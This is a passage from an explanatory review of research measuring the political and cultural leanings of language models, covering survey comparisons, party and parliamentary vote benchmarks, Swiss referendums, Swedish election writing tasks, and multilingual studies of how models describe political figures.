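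They also added short persuasive passages to some of the questions, such as an argument that immigration helps the economy. Conservative passages moved the models most in English, while liberal ones moved them most in simplified Chinese. A ceiling effect could produce this pattern if the models' answers are already more liberal in English.

In all three languages, the models' positions were clearly separate from those of the people who answered the survey in that language. Asking in Chinese changed a model's answers but didn't make them match those of Chinese respondents. Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since translation improved the matches they measured but left them imperfect.

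### What a national figure hides

All of these comparisons are open to the objection that people in the same country disagree. Durmus and colleagues accept this and describe using one set of answers per country as a simplifying assumption they needed for the comparison. How much the assumption weakens the comparison depends on the measure.

GlobalOpinionQA records the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. If a country is evenly split on a question, a model's answers must be evenly split to match it. The dataset doesn't break these shares down by group, so a researcher can't tell whether a model's answers are closer to those of urban or rural respondents, or of younger or older ones.

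The Inglehart–Welzel map also hides disagreement within a country, because it shows each country as a single point. Suppose half of a country's people rate abortion 1 out of 10 (never justifiable) and half rate it 10 (always justifiable). Their average is 5.5, the same as in a country where half choose 5 and half choose 6. A model that always answers 5 would appear close to both countries, although nobody in the divided one holds that view. A model's single answers are also hard to compare with averages of people's answers. Four of Nguyen and Ahmad's models always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, and a country could have that average only if every respondent answered 10.

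The loss matters most where politics and culture overlap. On many of the map's questions, liberal and conservative Americans would fall on either side of the point for the United States, some distance apart. GPT-4o's closest neighbour was Finland, but it may have been even closer to American liberals, which a map of countries can't show. The same set of answers could be described as Finnish or as typical of a liberal Californian.

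Using national figures is reasonable for comparing countries. Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede reported in 2012 that regions of the same country usually resemble one another more than they resemble regions across the border, and Inglehart and Welzel found that their two axes account for more than 70% of the differences between countries. Among individuals, the axes account for only 39% of the variation in Tao and colleagues' data. National figures can therefore show that a model's answers are closer to Sweden's than to Jordan's, but not which Swedes or Jordanians the model resembles.

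Country figures also depend on which questions people could be asked. The World Values Survey left some sensitive questions out of its questionnaire in mainland China, and Han and Liu had to omit them from their simplified Chinese prompts. For those questions, the survey has no mainland Chinese answers to compare with a model's.

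## Party positions and parliamentary votes

Polls measure what people think, but someone still has to decide which answers are left-wing. The publishers of the Political Compass Test do this for their own quiz, and Faulborn and colleagues had two annotators do it. Researchers can also compare a model with political parties, which publish positions on specific policies and vote on them in parliament. They can then count how often the model sides with each party without labelling the answers first. Political scientists have studied the ideology of these parties for decades, and a parliament with eight or fifteen parties gives a finer scale than the American two-party system. However, this method compares the model with organisations, whose positions depend on strategy and coalition deals as well as conviction.

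### Voting advice questionnaires

Many European voters prepare for elections with voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote. These websites ask voters for their views on a few dozen current proposals and show which parties gave the most similar answers. The parties usually answer the questions themselves, so researchers can get both policy questions and party positions from the same source.

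In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) combined questionnaires from Poland, Hungary, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland into a dataset called ProbVAA. It has 239 statements from elections between 2021 and 2023, including proposals to tax air traffic more heavily and to lower the voting age to 16.

Three annotators sorted the statements into eight policy areas taken from Smartvote: an outward-looking foreign policy, a liberal economy, restraint in public finances, law and order, limits on migration, environmental protection, the welfare state, and a liberal society. They also marked whether agreeing with a statement meant supporting or opposing the policy. In total, 193 statements received a label. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for migration but only 0.58 for law and order.

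The team then tested whether each model had a stable position on each statement. For each statement, they wrote three paraphrases, a version with "not" added, and a version that reversed the meaning without a negation. They used six instructions and swapped the order of the answer labels in each. A model with a stable position should give the same answer to the paraphrases as to the original statement, and the opposite answer to the two reversed versions.

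They also sampled 30 answers to every prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A stance counted as reliable only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive answers excluded both 45% and 55%. For example, a stance with 24 positive answers passes, because the interval is roughly 65 to 95%, but one with 18 fails, because the interval is roughly 40 to 80%. The political analysis used only statements that passed every test.

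The six models are old, and the small ones did badly. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer under all six instructions for 36% of the statements, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 70B handled paraphrases as consistently as the six students who took the same test. But every model did far worse than the students on the reversed statements, and the two smallest did no better than chance on them.

### A bias or a worldview

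Ceron and colleagues distinguish between a political bias and a political worldview. A model has a bias if it reliably prefers a particular policy. To have a worldview, it must also take consistent positions on related policies, roughly as a party does. By these definitions, a model that reliably favours higher fuel taxes and longer prison sentences has two biases but could still lack a worldview.

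The larger models showed a similar pattern. They supported the welfare state, a liberal society and, to varying degrees, environmental protection, all of which the team associates with the left. They also supported law and order and, mildly, liberal economic policy, which the team associates with the right. They had no consistent position on migration, and only one had a consistent position on foreign policy.

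When the team counted matches with party answers, the models still agreed most with left-wing parties. Part of this could have been an artefact, because left-wing and centre parties agreed with more of the statements than right-wing parties did, and most of the models also tended to agree. To check this, the team simulated one program that always agrees and one that always disagrees, and analysed the models' agreements and disagreements separately. The left-wing lean remained. Even when Llama 2 70B disagreed with a statement, its answer matched left-wing parties about four times as often as right-wing ones.

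The result on law and order is less reliable because annotators agreed least on that category, and the team did not repeat the separate analysis of agreements and disagreements for each policy area. If most of the law-and-order statements propose stricter measures, a model that tends to agree with any statement will appear to favor them. The team also tested every statement in English translation, so although the dataset covers seven countries, the results don't show how the models answer in those countries' languages.

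### Parliamentary motions as a benchmark

A questionnaire contains only the proposals its designers picked. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* instead uses everything a parliament voted on over several years.

| Parliament | Period | Motions | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
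| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

A motion usually opens with a preamble that argues for it. The researchers removed the preamble so that it wouldn't sway the model, and kept only the clauses that propose an action. They told each model to vote by replying only "for" or "against", with abstention as a third option in Spain. They recorded a party's vote as 1 if it was for the motion and −1 if it was against. The Spanish records list more than 270,000 votes by individual deputies, so the researchers used the majority within each party as its vote.

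The team used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties, to place models and parties on one map. One axis runs from economic left to right, and the other, called GAL–TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Experts have rated the parties but not the models, so the team estimated the models' ratings from their votes. They used partial least squares regression, which finds weighted sums of the votes that rise and fall with the expert ratings. If parties that vote to restrict asylum also have high GAL–TAN ratings, those votes get large weights. Applying the weights to a model's votes gives its position on the map. To check the method, the team left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings with a regression fitted to the others. These predictions explained 81 to 97% of the variation in the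 expert ratings.

In the Netherlands, the models' economic scores were between about 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, similar to those of the social-liberal D66 and the green and labour alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Their cultural scores were 5 to 6, close to the Christian democrats and far from the progressive parties, which score 1 to 2. In Norway, the models were further left and more progressive, near Labour and the parties to its left. In Spain, they formed a diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre, closest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties, and far from the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox. A model trained for Norwegian and another trained for Spanish followed the same pattern as the rest.

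The team also counted how often each model's votes matched each party's. The models were clearly on the left by this measure in all three countries. In the Netherlands, they matched parties such as the Socialists and the Party for the Animals most often, and the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy least often.

The two methods use the same votes, yet the Dutch map places the models among cultural moderates, while the vote count shows them siding with the progressive left. The map probably shifts the models towards the middle. The team fitted it to at most 15 parties, which vote in disciplined blocs, and a model whose votes follow no bloc will tend to land near the average party. The vote count, by contrast, can overstate agreement with the left. Suppose a left-wing party supports eight motions out of ten and a right-wing party supports four. A program that votes for every motion will agree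 with the first party 80% of the time and with the second 40%. The study gives no baseline of this kind, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from a tendency to vote in favour. Most of the models were also small, and the largest were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

The effect that a habit of saying yes or no can have is easier to see in Switzerland, where citizens vote on several national proposals a year and each party publishes a recommendation. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to the Smartvote questionnaire with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens, and less with parties further to the right.

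Barmettler then had nine leading models vote on 48 real referendums from 2021 to 2026, using summaries from the government's official booklets. One refused nearly every question. The other eight mostly agreed more with the centre and centre-right parties than with the left. They were 22 percentage points closer to the centrist party Die Mitte than to the Social Democrats, whereas on Smartvote they had been 4 points closer to the Social Democrats.

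Grok and Mistral disagreed with left-wing parties because they rejected most proposals. Grok approved 3 of the 48 and Mistral 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most changes will disagree with them whatever its politics.

Memorized referendum results are another possible explanation for the shift to the centre. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals, many of which the press had covered before the model was trained. Barmettler argues that memorized results couldn't produce the shift, because a result doesn't determine which party a vote matches. But a model that repeats the results will agree most with the parties that win most often, and in Swiss referendums those tend to be the centre parties. Barmettler also found no significant difference between votes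 held before and after each model's release, but the two models described in detail had only eight later votes each.

The experiment also tested whether language acts as a proxy for culture. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, so a model that had absorbed regional culture along with the language should answer the same proposals differently in French and German. Mistral gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half of the proposals, and GPT-5.4 on 98%. But the differences between French and German answers were not significantly correlated with the differences between the cantons (−0.23). This result doesn't support the idea that the differences in answers are cultural, though a test with 48 votes could have missed a modest relationship.

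### The same motion under another party's name

All of these tests measure a model's position. The parliamentary benchmark also has a test of unequal treatment, in which the team told the model which party had proposed a motion and left the text unchanged. They repeated this with every party in the parliament and calculated

entity bias = (share of motions supported with the party's name − share supported without a name) × 100

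If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 48 when told that they come from Vox, its score for Vox is −12.

Models tended to support motions less when they were attributed to parties on the right, namely the Dutch PVV and Forum for Democracy, the Norwegian Conservatives and Progress Party, and the Spanish People's Party and Vox. The effect was strong in GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Increases in support were smaller and less tied to ideology. Some models' reactions to party names look unrelated to politics. Mistral 7B became less favourable to nearly every Norwegian party, while Llama 2 7B generally became more favourable to parties in all three countries.

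The design is good because the text stays the same, so a position on the policy alone can't explain the change. But the test can't distinguish hostility to the party from an inference about what the text means. A short clause about "stricter rules for residence" leaves a lot open, and a careful human reader might also interpret it differently after learning that Vox wrote it.

A model's own position is also a poor guide to which party it will recommend. In a Danish test reported in *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026), the models' answers put them at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative. When the researchers asked for advice on behalf of invented voters, the models favoured the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance, and some never put the Conservatives first. A model advising German voters also showed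 no uniform preference for the left. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that it suggested the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters to parties on the issues they care about, and hardly ever suggested the left-wing Die Linke.

### Estimating ideology from votes

Most methods that political scientists use to place politicians on a scale need no left or right labels. Ideal-point estimation uses a table of who voted for what to give each legislator a position, with those who often vote together close to one another. It also gives each bill a dividing line between likely supporters and likely opponents. In the American Congress, the main dimension it produces separates the parties almost completely.

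Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, added models to such tables. They told each model to pretend to be a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or an ordinary voter, then gave it the bills, cases or survey questions that its real counterparts had faced. The first version covered 31 models. The expanded version, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used up to 43 models, the votes of 1,327 members of Congress, 1,749 court cases, and 46 policy questions that 60,000 Americans answered in 2022.

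The models' positions depended heavily on the group they were compared with. On bills, they covered most of the space between the two parties. On court cases, all of them were to the left of the moderate conservative justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. On the survey, every model was on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal on the survey, where it was well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

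Some of these positions are probably noise. In the first version, which had only 59 court cases, Llama 3.2 1B was the most conservative model, slightly to the right of Justice Brett Kavanaugh. In the expanded version, which used more cases and a different statistical method, it was one of the most liberal, to the left of Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. This very small model may have had no consistent legal leaning, but the method gives every voter a position, even one that answers almost at random.

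### When opposite answers cancel out

Aldahoul and colleagues first argued that the models look moderate because strong positions in opposite directions cancel out. In an invented example, two models answer two questions on a scale from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right).

| | Healthcare | Policing | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models have an average of 0, so both would appear centrist in a study that reported only the average. But Model A gives very partisan answers about healthcare and policing. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, distinguishes the two models.

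Mistral Large and Grok 4.1 Fast are real cases like Model A. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. In a test where other language models judged replies to real users' political questions, Grok's share of liberal replies exceeded its share of conservative ones by 7 percentage points, close to the 6-point gap for the old GPT models. But 66% of Grok's replies were neutral, compared with 81% of the GPT models' replies.

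However, cancelling fits the expanded survey data poorly as a general explanation. Aldahoul and colleagues found that about half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. There are too few extreme positions on the right to cancel those on the left, and the models' overall survey scores are not moderate.

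Calling a model "more liberal than the average strong Democrat" can also make it sound more extreme than it is. If 80% of strong Democrats support each of five healthcare proposals, the average strong Democrat supports four. A model that always gives the most popular answer among strong Democrats supports all five and so counts as more liberal, although a third or more of strong Democrats would probably support all five too.

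To measure consistency, the team coded each survey answer as 1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and calculated the variance, which is 0 if all answers point the same way and 1 if they are evenly split. The models averaged 0.60, almost the same as strong partisans (0.61), while the median voter scored 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means that about 18% of a model's answers go against its usual side. The models were less consistent on bills and court cases. Their median variance was 0.66 on bills, which corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 between the parties, and 0.99 on court cases, which is close to 50–50. The team describes both as roughly even splits, but that is accurate only for the court cases.

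The models' answers to the survey questions also provide some evidence that instruction tuning contributes to the left lean. Before instruction tuning, two of the three models were near the political centre and the third, Llama 3.1 70B, was somewhat to the left on the 2022 questions. Afterwards, all three were close to strong Democrats. However, this is a small sample, and the result does not fit well with the study of training data, in which most base models already showed the pattern.

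### The Swedish election of 2026

Many voters ask chatbots for help with writing. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested how six models handle such requests in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 proposals from three popular voting advice applications and added 10 of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief, a speech or a social media post, and wrote each task in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which made 148,302 requests across the six models.

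Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five classes from entirely in favour (2) to entirely against (−2), leaving out refusals. A model's position on an issue is its average over the neutral requests. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, so its score is

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

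The other five models averaged 0.83. The parties' answers use the same scale, without a zero, so the team could calculate the average distance between each model and each party over the 97 proposals. Some of the results are below.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
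| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were nearest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties was statistically significant for any model. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, and it was more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender. Chalmers University of Technology summarised the finding in the title of its press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

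The distances don't fully support the term "middle ground." Parties always score 1 or 2 in either direction, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. It would be nearest to the party that most often scored 1 rather than 2, whatever its ideology. All the distances in the study are within this range. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

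The other models often ended up in the middle because they wrote in favour of almost any proposal. No model wrote mostly negative texts on any issue when the request was neutral. On average, texts from the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), a conservative demand. They even leaned towards prison sentences for children (0.63). Some of the "neutral" requests encourage this, such as the paper's example, which is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. When left-wing and right-wing proposals both receive support, the positions cancel out, as they do for Model A.

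The results are therefore good evidence that the models will help write for either side and that Grok differs from the rest, but weaker evidence that the models are centrist. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not finished checking the automatic labels against human judgements, and they sent each request without the chat history that a regular user would have.

### What "left" means in different party systems

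Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their result with an American study in which all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. They suggest that Sweden is generally further left than the United States, with higher taxes and more social welfare. The same answers could then count as left-wing in the United States and centrist in Sweden. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different issues, and almost any model that avoids taking sides would have looked centrist on the Swedish distances.

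The policies grouped together as "left" also differ between countries, so whether a model's answers form a consistent worldview depends partly on which parties exist. Ceron and colleagues treat support for both the welfare state and law and order as a sign that a model has no consistent worldview. But roughly the same combination is the programme of Sweden's largest party, the Social Democrats, who are moderately left-wing on the economy and have moved to the right on crime and defence.

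Some conflicts don't fit the scale. The Spanish models were close to both a left-wing and a centrist Catalan party, which differ on economics but share a position on Catalonia. The proposals in the Swedish study include adopting the euro, a question with no American equivalent. The parliamentary results aren't fully comparable across countries, even on the Chapel Hill axes, which experts apply across Europe. The models appear further left in Norway than in the Netherlands, but they voted on different motions, and the team fitted a separate map for each parliament. The difference could come from the models, the motions or the parties.

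When a study finds that a model is "left of centre" in five countries, each result is therefore relative to that country's party system. The results can show which side the model's answers tend to favour in each country's political debates, but not whether those answers are closer to Swedish or to Spanish attitudes.

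## Political figures and official statements in several languages

Political parties differ from country to country, but people in most countries have heard of Edward Snowden. Researchers can ask a model about him in Arabic and in French without translating a survey question or deciding what "left" means in each place. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models about 3,991 people in this way. They define "ideology" as a set of beliefs about how society should be ordered and how to achieve that order.

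### Choosing and tagging the people

The names come from Pantheon, a database of about 89,000 notable people with Wikipedia biographies. The team kept people born after 1850 who lived past 1920 and who have a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They then gave each person a popularity score:

popularity = ln(L) + ln(v) − ln(c)

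L is the number of Wikipedia editions that cover the person, v is the number of page views outside the English edition, and c measures how unevenly those views are spread over time. The team kept all activists, diplomats and political scientists on the list regardless of score. Politicians and military figures needed a score of at least 13, people in other potentially political occupations, such as writers and judges, needed 15, and everybody else needed 16. A person with articles in 20 editions, 50,000 views and a c of 0.8 scores 14.0, which is enough for a politician but not for a writer. Politicians and military figures make up more than half of the final list, and the "everybody else" group, which includes the footballer Romelu Lukaku, makes up more than a quarter.

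In the test, the model first receives a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then receives its own answer, presented as something "someone" wrote, and has to choose what the writer probably thinks of Snowden, from very negative to very positive. In an example from Buyl and colleagues' 2024 preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Snowden's leaks, the espionage charges and his asylum in Russia, and noted that some people call him a hero and others a traitor. It then rated this text as neutral.

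The second stage is a forced choice, but the first resembles an ordinary question to a chatbot, as Röttger and colleagues had recommended. The team also tried asking for a moral evaluation of each person, but this often led to refusals.

To summarise thousands of ratings, the team had GPT-4 assign each person tags from a list of 61, based on their English Wikipedia summary. They adapted the tags from the Manifesto Project, which codes the contents of party manifestos. Many concepts have two tags, one for supporters and one for critics. Snowden received eight tags, including human rights, civic-mindedness, criticism of the United States and a positive attitude to Russia. The last is doubtful, since living in Russia and holding its citizenship don't show what he thinks of it. Because of this tag, a model that writes warmly about Snowden as a privacy campaigner scores slightly higher on sympathy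 for Russia. Such errors would mostly average out over many people only if they were random. The team spot-checked the tags but did not systematically compare them with human judgements.

### From ratings to a map

Buyl and colleagues treat each model in each language as a separate respondent, which gives 77 respondents. They convert the ratings to numbers from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and average them for each tag, so each respondent has 61 scores.

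Some respondents give higher ratings than others, and most people on the list get positive ratings from almost everyone. The team therefore adjusts the scores for each respondent's average and each tag's average. The invented example below shows the adjusted scores in brackets.

| Respondent | People tagged "equality" | People tagged "nationalism" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (+0.05) | 0.40 (−0.05) |
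| B | 0.90 (−0.05) | 0.70 (+0.05) |

Respondent B rates the equality campaigners higher than A does, but its adjusted score for them is lower because B rates everyone highly. The study's findings about which models "favour" which figures are relative in the same way. A model that appears critical of human rights activists may still praise them, but less than it praises other people.

Principal component analysis, the method behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, then combines the 61 tag scores into two axes that keep as much of the variation between respondents as possible. Two axes can keep a lot of it because many of the scores rise and fall together. For instance, a respondent that rates equality campaigners relatively favorably usually does the same for defenders of minorities.

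The first axis accounts for 54.7% of the variation and the second for 11.3%. The method produces axes without labels, so Buyl and colleagues interpret them from the tags that contribute most. They describe the first as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and the second as running from a position critical of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power.

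The 54.7% is a share of the differences between these 77 respondents, not of political ideology in general, and it may be inflated. One person can have many tags, so a model's rating of Snowden counts toward eight of its 61 averages. Averages that share people tend to move together even if the tags have no ideological connection, and this makes a single axis appear to explain more of the differences.

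### Differences by language, region and company

Models answering in English, French and Spanish are on the progressive side of the map, and those answering in Arabic, Chinese and Russian are closer to conservative nationalism. In the three Western languages, models relatively favour people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and the environment. In Arabic they relatively favour free-market advocates, in Chinese they are more pro-China, and in Russian they are more critical of the West.

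Differences by model origin look similar. Western models favour figures associated with human rights and equality, while Chinese models are more favourable to China. The two models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, differ most from the rest and are at the conservative end of the map. Google's Gemini and the French and Spanish answers of Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, are at the other end. However, Teuken is a small model that answered "very negative" unusually often. Adjusting for its average doesn't fully correct for this, so its position may have little to do with Europe.

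The team also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable mainly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country differ too. Among American models answering in English, Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was relatively favourable to China and Russia.

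Buyl and colleagues report that the Anthropic and OpenAI models resemble Grok, and that Meta's models resemble Gemini. But the researchers compared each company's models with all the other American models, so one outlier can make the rest look alike. Suppose Gemini gives human rights campaigners an average score of 0.9 and the other four companies' models give them 0.7. Each of the four is 0.05 below the average of the other American models, so all four appear to lean away from human rights, even though only Gemini is unusual.

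### Do models reflect their creators?

The study's title is a claim about the creators' ideology, which the team never measured. They know where each company is based and compare the results with what one would expect of a company from that place. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, was more cautious in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. He said that the models' viewpoints match what people commonly perceive to be their creators' views.

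A match could arise because a company wants its model to take certain positions, because the law requires them, or because the available text already contains them. Buyl and colleagues state that they did not try to identify the cause, but they suggest that the regional differences point to design choices as well as to the text available in each language. Their regional averages are weak evidence for this, because models from different regions support different languages. Of the six languages, Jais and Silma support only Arabic and English, and the Russian models only Russian and English, while several American models support all six. Arabic answers therefore make up a much larger part of the Arab average than of the Western one. Comparisons among American models and among Chinese models are cleaner because the language is the same, but even these can't distinguish a company's intentions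 from its choice of training text.

Other research shows that training text can shift a model even when its developer does not intend it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public training dataset for text that matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of its Chinese documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them.

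The team then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on more of this material. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese news on the same topics had a weaker effect. Commercial American models also answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. In a comparison of 37 countries, models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with more state control of the media, though this result is only a correlation. The material is also plentiful in some smaller languages, with state media supplying up to 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

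Evidence also suggests that who made a model affects how it responds to political questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models at most 2.8%. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language of the question made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or American. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on less sensitive topics, so a general difference in quality or caution is unlikely to explain it.

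Pan and Xu think the likely cause is regulation. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies need approval before releasing a model to the public. The researchers can't prove this explanation because they only observed finished models. If they are right, the models reflect what the state demands of their creators, which may be quite different from what the engineers believe.

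Buyl and colleagues discarded about 14% of all answers because the model had refused or because its description didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary. The Wikipedia check is sensible for removing answers in which a model has confused two people, but it can also hide differences between models. A Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The check would remove that answer as an error, though it may be the result of censorship. The map therefore probably understates how differently Chinese and American models treat dissidents.

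### Models as judges and Wikipedia as the source

Each model rates its own text, so its score depends on both how it describes a person and how it rates that description. Two models could write identical paragraphs about Snowden and get different scores because one rates the paragraph as neutral and the other as positive. Buyl and colleagues accept this and treat both parts as expressions of the model's ideology. They rejected using a single judge for all the texts because its own ideology would have affected every score. Having every model rate every text would have been very expensive.

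These are good reasons for the main experiment, but a smaller check would have been feasible. If all 19 models had rated the same few hundred descriptions, the team could have estimated how much the models differ as judges. Without this, we can't tell whether a Chinese model writes more critically about an activist or rates a plain account of an arrest as critical. A user who reads only the description would notice only a difference in the writing.

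Wikipedia has an even larger role, since the team used it to find, rank and tag the people and to check the descriptions. Requiring a summary in six languages favours internationally famous people. Americans and other Westerners are over-represented, and Africans are under-represented. The tags come only from English summaries, so how English-speaking editors describe people largely determines who counts as corrupt or as a supporter of peace.

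This can also distort comparisons between regions. Suppose most people tagged as supporters of human rights are Westerners or opponents of non-Western governments. A model that merely rates people from its own region more favorably would then appear to have a position on human rights. Buyl and colleagues mention this problem but don't correct for it. Comparing models on political figures from one country at a time would help, because the figures would then all have the same origin.

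### Why the team defines no neutral point

Every score in the study compares respondents with one another, and Buyl and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding which model is neutral. They cite the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci for the view that the idea of ideological neutrality is badly posed and possibly harmful. They also draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's view that a healthy democracy lets opposing ideologies compete openly instead of suppressing their differences.

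De Bie gives a more practical argument in Dolan's interview. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as a neutral account of an issue, and even a model that presents several viewpoints has to choose what to emphasise. He concludes that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". A description of Snowden has to mention either the surveillance programmes or the espionage charges first, and there is no rule for choosing the order that both his admirers and his critics accept.

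If neutrality has no agreed definition, a government that requires it can supply its own. Buyl and colleagues would prefer rules that make companies disclose their design choices and that prevent a few models from dominating the market. De Bie compares this to press freedom, and *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?* (De Bie, 2026) draws a parallel with John Milton's protest against England's licensing of printed books.

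The argument is convincing as a warning about enforcement, but the data support it less than the team suggests. They present the differences between models as evidence that neutrality depends on culture, but models would also differ if neutrality were well defined and most of them fell short of it. The philosophical argument therefore has to be convincing without this evidence, and it doesn't rule out weaker standards. For example, we can tell that calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is wrong without defining neutrality. The argument is also compatible with Fisher and colleagues' view that models can be more or less neutral, at least where people on both sides would recognise an account as fair.

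### Statements in their original language

CIVICS is a dataset of 699 statements in German, Italian, French, Turkish and English on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) collected the statements from nine national contexts, counting English-speaking and French-speaking Canada separately. In *CIVICS*, they asked whether models handle the values of different countries differently, a question Johnson and colleagues had asked earlier about GPT-3.

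Many of the statements come from governments and public institutions, and others from news agencies, civil rights groups and political parties. In one, the far-right German party AfD demands an end to legal and social privileges for Turkish citizens in Germany. In another, the Italian LGBTQI organisation Arcigay accuses Giorgia Meloni's majority of targeting LGBTQI people with propaganda.

Pistilli and colleagues had native or near-native speakers on their team select existing texts in each language, because translation can lose the way a country's institutions express a value. Many multilingual tests instead translate statements written in English. The disadvantage of using existing texts is that the statements don't match across languages. All 32 from French-speaking Canada are about LGBTQI rights, and only eight of the English ones, all British, are about immigration. If a model agrees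 more often in English than in Italian, the reason may be the language or the particular statements.

Five of the researchers labelled the statements with the values they express, such as "anti-discrimination" or "right to housing", and three of the five labelled each statement. They based the definitions of these values on human rights documents, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. After discussion, all three annotators chose the same set of labels for 638 statements, or 91%. The labels describe values in terms of rights, which suits a statement from Arcigay better than one from a party that wants to restrict immigration. The team included Turkish to reach beyond the West, but all five annotators were White and lived in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

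### Agreement and refusals

The first experiment tested seven base models. The team asked about each statement in six ways, three positive ("Is the following statement true?") and three negative ("Is the following statement false?"), and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They recorded agreement or disagreement if the model gave consistent answers, and a neutral rating otherwise.

Neutral was the most common result, followed by agreement. A neutral result often reflects something like confusion. For example, a model that answers yes to every question affirms that a statement is both true and false, and the method records this as neutral. Larger models gave clear positions more often, perhaps because they handled the negative questions better. Disagreement was most common in Italian, and agreement was most common in English.

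The second experiment prompted five chat models to assess whether a statement was true and then explain their answers. Command-R, one of the five, also rated how far each answer agreed with the statement and marked refusals. The answers could differ completely. For example, Command-R classified the AfD's demand as false, Gemma as inappropriate, and Llama 3 as true.

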